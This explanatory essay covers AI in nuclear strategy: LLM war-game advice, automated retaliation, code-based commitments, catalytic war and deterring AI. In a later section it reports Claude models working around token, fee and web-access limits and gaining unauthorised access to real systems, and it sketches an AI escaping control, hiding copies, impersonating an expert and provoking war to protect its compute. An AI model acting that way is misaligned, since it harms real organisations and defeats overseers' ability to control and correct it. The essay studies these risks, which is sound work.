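Inconsistent advice from an AI model could cause trouble if several government offices consulted the same model. If the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five and five offices ask it the same question, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one office gets that recommendation. Staff there may not know that the other offices got different advice.

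The recommendations also depended on the country. Models chose a nuclear threat or attack 31 percent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. This gap may reflect the countries' different nuclear policies rather than bias. When advising China, for example, the models sometimes mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

The language of a prompt can affect a model's advice as much as the country involved. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise an invented country on whether to launch nuclear weapons at a rival that had none. The instructions said that the country's leaders expected to win and that a launch guaranteed victory. In a version where the country was going to win anyway, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of the English runs and in none of the Japanese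 ones.

Touchent then kept the instructions in English but added a sentence telling Claude which language to reason in. Claude launched in 93 percent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 percent when told to reason in Japanese. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the difference is large. GPT-5.2 launched almost every time in every language, although it had rarely escalated to a nuclear strike in Payne's games without deadlines.

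These experiments are good evidence that a model's restraint in one test is a poor predictor of its restraint in another. A government that had tested its AI adviser in hundreds of imaginary crises could still be surprised by its advice in a real one.

These results provide much less evidence about whether a superintelligence would be aggressive. Today's models learned from human writing, including Cold War books on nuclear strategy, and a system trained differently might behave differently. A superintelligence might also think of options the researchers hadn't listed, or realise that it was being tested. Games between models also don't show what a president would do with an AI's advice.

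### Advice that leaders cannot check

A president can ask a general how he reached a conclusion, but might be unable to follow the reasoning of a much more intelligent AI. A long record of good advice would help the president decide whether to trust the AI, but nuclear crises are too rare to provide one. Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even an AI that only detects missile launches would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there is no large dataset of real ones.

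Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine and stop looking for its mistakes. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. An officer used to a system that was almost never wrong might have believed the warning.

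Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first and too little after it improves, until their expectations match its performance. If developers replaced their AI every few months, leaders might never use one system long enough to learn how much to trust it.

The harm that bad AI advice could do depends on the nuclear balance. Suppose leaders see a 5 percent chance that a rival is about to strike, and their AI estimates 60 percent. In the earlier example based on Ellsberg's work, leaders who think retaliation is only 10 percent likely will strike first if they put the chance of a rival strike above 9 percent. They would reach 9.4 percent by giving the AI's estimate a weight of 8 percent and the rest to their own. If they think retaliation is 90 percent likely, the threshold is 89 percent, and they would hold back even if they fully accepted the AI's estimate. But they might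 also rely on the AI to estimate the chance of retaliation, and then one faulty system could supply both numbers.

Human judgement is unreliable too. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, ran survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans and found several habits of mind that increase support for nuclear strikes. People judge risks by their feelings, and they feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. They also judge an option by comparing it with the other options they are given.

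The last habit gives a lot of influence to whoever or whatever writes the list of options. A nuclear strike on one base may look moderate next to a strike on 20. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball warns that algorithms may give commanders under pressure a list that omits creative solutions. Jensen and colleagues found some evidence that the options offered affect the choice. When they added "None of the above" to a sample of their crisis questions, the models chose it 19 percent of the time. In their questions on arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing conditional cooperation.

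AI could also help leaders who have too much information to take in. Horowitz notes that if AI recognised a missile launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think. But he also warns that AI may speed up conventional war so much that governments fear losing before they can make a considered decision. They might then prepare to launch nuclear weapons as soon as they receive a warning, or let junior officers decide whether to launch.

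### Schelling's threat and the Soviet Perimeter system

Automatic retaliation addresses an old weakness of nuclear threats: carrying one out would usually be suicidal. Thomas Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance." Leaders can take steps that make nuclear war more likely to start against their wishes, without threatening to start one on purpose. The other side may back down to avoid sharing that risk.

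People usually compare automatic retaliation to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window will probably win, because only the other driver can now prevent a crash. A nuclear power could do something similar by letting a computer decide whether to launch, since a computer takes no account of how ruinous a war would be unless someone programs it to.

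The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, during the Cold War. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not communicate with the country's leaders, it gave an officer in a protected bunker the authority to launch, so a person still made the final decision. Horowitz notes that experts disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it.

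Requiring two separate signs of an attack makes a false alarm less likely. Suppose the sensors have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly reporting an explosion in a given year, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that the communications link is down at that moment. If these failures are independent, both would happen together about once in 100,000 years. But a single accident, such as a Soviet bomb exploding near a Soviet command centre, could both set off the sensors and cut the link. An enemy with a superintelligence might also fake both signs, or switch the system off without anyone noticing.

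### Whether automatic threats work better

Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue that a government could also use such a system to bully other countries. They tested the idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO uses missiles or aircraft against Russian troops. In one version President Putin decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if NATO does so.

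| Participants | Thought nuclear use was more likely with the automatic system? | More willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public (2023) | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes |
| About 1,060 members of the public (2024) | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament (2024) | No, about 39 percent in both versions | Yes, by about 9 percentage points |

In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, written for a wider audience in August, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) said that automation made the threats more credible and people more willing to back down. Only the first experiment clearly found both effects. The result for members of Parliament is the most relevant to policy, but it is also the hardest to explain, because they were more willing to back down even though they did not think an attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians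 may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought voters would forgive them for giving in to a machine.

Participants in the experiments were also told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the threat, which made it unusually believable. In a real crisis, NATO would have good reason to suspect a bluff. Suppose Russia would gain 10 units if NATO backed down and lose 100 in a nuclear war. If an ordinary bluff worked 40 percent of the time and Russia lost nothing when it failed, Russia would gain 4 units on average. If an automatic threat worked 49 percent of the time and led to nuclear war otherwise, Russia would lose about 46 units on average. Even if the machine never made a mistake, the automatic threat would be better than the bluff only if NATO backed down more than about 95 percent of the time.

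Russia would therefore be much better off claiming to have switched the system on while secretly keeping a way to stop it. If NATO realized this, a threat of automatic retaliation might be no more convincing than an ordinary one.

Any risk of accident makes a real system even less attractive. In the first experiment, participants thought an accidental launch was 13 percentage points more likely with the automatic system, though the members of Parliament saw no significant difference. Schwartz and Horowitz say countries should not build such systems. But they note that fear of an accident might persuade an opponent to back down, so a reckless government might not try very hard to reassure anyone.

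### Which countries would automate

Automation makes more sense for a country that fears a disarming strike. Suppose an attacker would hold back if it thought retaliation was more than 1 percent likely. A country with a 90 percent chance of retaliating already deters that attacker, so raising the chance to 95 percent adds no deterrence. A country whose chance is only 0.5 percent, because a surprise attack would kill its leaders, could restore deterrence by automating its response.

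Horowitz theorizes that governments are more likely to use AI in dangerous ways the less confident they are that they could retaliate after a first strike. Confident governments have good reasons to avoid such uses, because armed forces want weapons that work reliably and stay under their control, and leaders want to decide for themselves whether to escalate.

There is little evidence for or against the theory so far. In 2016 an American general said that the new B-21 bomber would have a crew, partly because it would carry nuclear weapons. Russia has been developing Poseidon, the uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Horowitz expects most countries to avoid such weapons and treats Poseidon as a large exception. Because Russia has a huge arsenal, Poseidon fits his theory only if Russian leaders still doubt that enough of their other weapons would survive an attack and get past American defences.

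Horowitz is writing about AI built for particular tasks, not AGI. If his theory also applies to superintelligence, the country that is behind in AI has the most to fear from a disarming strike and so the strongest reason to automate retaliation. It would also have to build its automatic system with worse AI than its rival's and protect it from that rival's better hacking.

### Promises to keep people in control

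Most nuclear powers have promised that people will make the decision to launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed themselves to human control "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025). China and the United States agreed in November 2024 that people should control nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* adds Russia, India and Pakistan, which leaves out only Israel and North Korea among the nuclear powers.

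Schwartz and Horowitz, however, say that Russia has made no such pledge. The disagreement may come from the loose wording of governments' statements. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds that countries have not agreed on what terms such as "human control" mean. Kimball considers the principle necessary but insufficient, because there are no agreed rules or ways to hold anyone to account.

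The promises to keep a person in control do little about bad AI advice, because a president who orders a launch on an AI's recommendation has formally kept them. The 2022 statement goes further than most by mentioning the information behind the decision, but it does not specify how much of that information may come from a machine.

Governments have not shown much urgency. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving AI for nuclear operations a lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence and office work. That may have kept the risk down for now. At a UN conference on 4 December, 75 countries that want to abolish nuclear weapons urged the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* that all nine nuclear-armed countries had boycotted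 the meeting.

### Promises written in code

Very capable AI might make some promises easier to trust because a rival could read the program that would carry them out. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 how this could work and called the result a program equilibrium.

Imagine two countries that must each decide whether to race for superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A country that races alone gets 5, and its rival gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both would normally race. Now suppose each country hands the decision to a program that can read the other program's code. The program could hold back if the other is an exact copy of itself, and race otherwise. If both countries use this program, each gets 3 points. A country that switches to any other program faces a rival that races, so it gets at most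 1 point.

Later researchers designed programs that can cooperate without being identical, as long as each can prove that the other will cooperate. In principle, this would solve the commitment problem, because a rising power could show its rival that its future decisions were already fixed.

In practice, the program would have to control what the country did. A government could show inspectors one program and run another, or cut the power to a machine whose decision it disliked. Today's AI models are also much harder to read than ordinary code, since their behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody fully understands.

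Kimball suggests automated "firebreaks" in nuclear command systems, which would block AI from taking steps that lead to escalation. A firebreak could be a small program with one job, which would be easier to inspect than a superintelligence. Two countries might let each other check such a program, but inspectors would also have to confirm that it was connected to the real command system, which is one of each country's most closely guarded secrets.

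If countries could easily make binding promises, they could also easily make binding threats. A country could publish a program that would attack unless its rival gave up some territory, and the rival's best response would be to concede. Each country would therefore want to commit first, which could lead to a commitment race.

Suppose a successful threat wins 10 units from the other side, and each side loses 100 in a war. If each country must choose before seeing what the other has done, a threat is worthwhile as long as the other is less than 10 percent likely to make one too. If each made a threat 10 percent of the time, both would do so, and go to war, in 1 percent of such disputes. AI that could write and activate a threat within seconds would leave little time to check whether the rival had already made one. A country might even avoid checking, because once it knew its rival had committed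 itself, its best choice would be to give way.

Governments could reduce this danger by committing to respond only in kind, or by building in a delay during which people could withdraw a threat. But they would still have to agree on what counts as a response in kind. If one country's program treated the sabotage of a data centre as a minor offence and the other's treated it as an act of war, the two countries could follow their published rules and still end up fighting.

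## Whether an AI acting on its own could start a war or be deterred

Deterrence between states assumes that governments control their weapons and agents, so that the victim of an attack knows whom to blame and threaten. An AI that no government controlled would undermine that assumption. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a RAND researcher advised policymakers to prepare for AGI with enough autonomy "to be considered an independent actor on the global stage." Such an AI could be dangerous even without nuclear weapons, because it might provoke governments that have them.

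### Catalytic war

A catalytic war is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately provokes. Strategists usually imagined the third party as a smaller nuclear power, an ally of one side, or a terrorist group. The third party might not want a war. For example, an ally could stir up a crisis just to make its protector come to its aid.

A false news story has already prompted a nuclear threat. In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened a nuclear attack on Pakistan if it interfered in Syria. The Modern War Institute recounts that Pakistan's defence minister reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry then said the story was fictitious.

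In September 2026 Ankit Panda, who writes a newsletter on nuclear weapons, suggested in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* that the third party could be an AI. Panda (2026) considers systems that pay for their own computing power through online work or theft, and so keep running without human help. They would be much harder to shut down than a model in one company's data centre. Panda thinks the world is probably getting closer to such systems, but he doesn't claim that one exists.

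### From motive to misattribution

To start a catalytic war, an AI would need a motive, access to something it could use, and a provocation that people believed. The victim would also have to blame the wrong party.

The motive is the most speculative part. An AI that depends on data centres and power stations would have good reason to avoid a nuclear war, but it might still risk provoking a crisis. In one of Panda's scenarios, two nuclear powers are tightening their control over computing, and an AI that would lose its computers sets them against each other. Suppose the AI would lose 10 units of value under the new controls and 100 in a nuclear war. If a provocation had a 50 percent chance of stopping the controls and a 2 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, the AI would gain 3 units on average. Nobody has seen an AI form such a plan.

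How hard it would be for an AI to gain access depends on the target. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Lindsay writes that the difficulty of gaining covert remote control of nuclear command systems "cannot be overstated." Most of Panda's scenarios do not involve those systems. An AI could pay a militia to attack across a disputed border, or break into a poorly protected network and send false messages between governments.

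An AI acting on its own could also pose online as a human expert on one country's missiles. After years of accurate posts, it could use a crisis to publish fake evidence that the country had moved warheads to a forward base. The rival's analysts might believe it because the source had never been wrong. This is plausible because people have run long deceptions of this kind, but the analysts would probably check the claim against their own satellite images. Panda accepts that the analysts might also have AI as capable as the impostor.

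An AI acting on its own could start a war through misattribution, the route that requires the fewest new assumptions. Acton had already warned in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that a state in a confrontation might blame its opponent for a third party's cyber operation. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to a newsletter, *FP! Week In Review, Briefly #12* (2025), the participants suspected culprits ranging from China to terrorists to a rogue AI, and each possibility required a very different response.

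A single AI would be unlikely to complete all four steps needed to start a catalytic war. If it had a 1 in 10 chance at each step, given success at the earlier ones, its overall chance would be 1 in 10,000. If 1,000 such systems acted independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10 percent. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has the data to estimate the real ones.

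AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Panda's argument, because in his scenarios people still decide to launch.

### What Claude did on real websites

AI systems already take actions that nobody ordered, though on a far smaller scale than starting a war. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of unintended action by its model Claude. It had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access.

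Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It said the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one of these cases, Claude told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

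Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than some earlier ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports on a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

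These incidents show that AI can get into some real systems without anyone intending it, but they provide little evidence that an AI would have a motive to start a catalytic war. Anthropic found that the models in the four incidents pursued no goal beyond their assigned exercises and sometimes tried to stop the task. The models never tried to work with other agents or to hide what they had done. The tests also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models.

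### What a threat needs in its target

A threat deters only if its target has something to lose, understands the threat, and expects to be better off if it holds back.

Threats that deter governments might have little effect on an AI. It may not care what happens to any particular city, and if it cares only about finishing one task, it may not mind being deleted afterwards. Even for an AI that wants to keep running, the threat of deletion is weak if it has hidden copies of itself. If there are 100 copies and investigators have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each one, they have only a 0.6 percent chance of finding them all. Hidden copies protect an AI much as missile submarines protect a country's ability to retaliate. A threat to freeze its money or cut off its computing power might work better, because carrying it out would set the AI back even if some copies survived.

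A very capable AI would understand a threat but might not believe it was real. Developers often test models in invented situations, as Payne did with his simulated nuclear crises, so a model might mistake a real warning for another test. Making the situation look more real may not be enough to deter it. When Anthropic edited the record of one incident to add stronger signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 recognised a greater risk of real harm but attacked anyway.

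The hardest condition for deterring an AI may be convincing it that restraint will be rewarded. Suppose an AI wants only to keep running, and its developers will certainly replace it next month. It would do better to attempt escape even with a 1 percent chance of success, and a threat to delete it for trying would not deter it, since it will stop running anyway. If staying gave it a 50 percent chance of being kept running, it would do better to attempt escape only if its chance of success was above 50 percent.

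So far, developers have relied more on denial than on threats. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a monitor that detects when a model tries to break out of a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This works regardless of the model's goals, but only while the model runs on computers its developer controls.

### Trade instead of threats

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose giving an AI a reason not to attack people. They consider AI systems that plan strategically, have goals that conflict with people's, and are strong enough that either side might win a conflict. Their argument depends only on how these systems behave, not on whether they are conscious.

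The law now treats an AI as its owner's property. A company has good reason to delete or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and the AI has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein represent the conflict with these payoffs, in which an "attack" by people includes shutting the AI down:

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
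| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI face a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. Threatening the AI with legal penalties does not deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

A promise not to delete the AI might help, but only if both sides gained more from the AI's obedience than from their alternatives. Suppose the AI could get 1,000 by fighting, and people could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. If the AI's work for people produced 5,000, the AI could have 1,500 and people 3,500, but no split of 3,999 would satisfy both. The AI would also doubt the promise, because people would have to give something up to keep it. If people expected the AI to grow stronger, they would have the same reason to attack early that a declining state has.

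Salib and Goldstein therefore want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, own property and sue. Courts could not enforce a contract not to start a war, because the winner could abolish them, but they could enforce small deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine design. If each trade is worth 3 units to each side, each gains more than 5,000 units after 1,667 trades, and peace is worth more than even a successful surprise attack.

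This result assumes that the trading will continue. If the chance that the relationship ends after each trade is more than 0.06 percent, the expected gains never reach 5,000. With one trade a day, that is about 20 percent per year. Salib and Goldstein say that valuing future gains less would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but if the discount per trade is above roughly the same rate, no number of trades is enough. Even when trade is worth more than a surprise attack, a side that expects the other to attack still does better by attacking.

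A more serious objection is that the AI may become too strong to need the deal. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each could expect 40 percent from fighting, so there are many peaceful splits that both would prefer. But if the AI were 99 percent sure of winning and the war would destroy only 1 percent, it could expect about 98 percent from fighting, and people could keep the peace only by giving up nearly everything.

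Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that didn't need to fear people or trade with them would have no reason to cooperate, and that an AI could use its earnings to reach that point. They reply that without rights it would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They also argue that the law could withdraw rights from an AI that used its wealth to become more dangerous, and that people might remain useful for a long time, because a very capable AI would still gain by leaving less valuable work to them.

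The reply is persuasive only if the AI would otherwise attack soon. With different payoffs, an AI that expected to lose might wait, and giving it an income could then increase the danger. A rule against becoming more dangerous would also be hard to enforce, because an AI could also use computing power bought for medical research to design weapons. The proposal therefore looks more useful for AI of roughly human ability than for superintelligence.

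The model also treats humanity as one player, but nuclear powers are rivals. If one country honoured its contracts with an AI and another tried to delete it, the AI would have a reason to help the first against the second. The second country might then regard the AI as part of its enemy's forces.

In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein suggest that a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically, could destroy resources an AI wanted if the AI took over. This would again be deterrence by punishment, and a malfunction could cause the destruction the system was meant to prevent. An AI strong enough to take over might also disable the system first.

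### A truthful denial that nobody believes

A government may have to answer for an AI's actions even if nobody ordered them. Suppose an American AI broke into a Chinese air-defence network during a crisis. The president could truthfully tell Beijing that the AI had acted without orders, but a president who had ordered the attack would say the same. If Chinese leaders thought there was a 40 percent chance that the attack was deliberate, the denial alone should not change their estimate.

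An offer to open the AI's records would be more convincing. Suppose an innocent government would make that offer half the time, but a guilty one would make it only 5 percent of the time because it would have to forge the records. The offer should then cut China's estimate of the probability of guilt from 40 percent to about 6 percent, and a refusal should raise it to about 56 percent. But an innocent government might refuse because the records would reveal what its best AI can do. Even complete records might not prove that nobody had secretly trained the AI to attack.

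Anthropic could be fairly open about its incidents because they involved commercial models and security exercises. It notified the affected organisations, published one record in full, and prepared records to share with METR, an outside group that tests AI models. Even so, its first search missed an incident from January 2026, which it found no earlier than August. A government in a nuclear crisis might have only hours to find out what its AI had done.

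Governments have had to explain unintended launches before. In March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, and two days later it blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan did not retaliate, but it found the explanation inadequate and called for a joint investigation, which never took place. India later dismissed three air force officers over the launch. The launch happened in a fairly calm period, and the missile killed nobody.

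If rivals readily accepted the excuse that an AI had acted alone, governments could order attacks and blame their AI. A victim might therefore hold the owner's government responsible whether or not it had ordered the attack, and demand compensation and the shutdown of the system instead of retaliating. A government could meet those demands if the AI ran in a known data centre, but it could not promise to shut down the kind of AI Panda describes, which might be running on rented computers in a dozen countries. If that AI attacked again, the victim would have even more reason to think the government had been lying.
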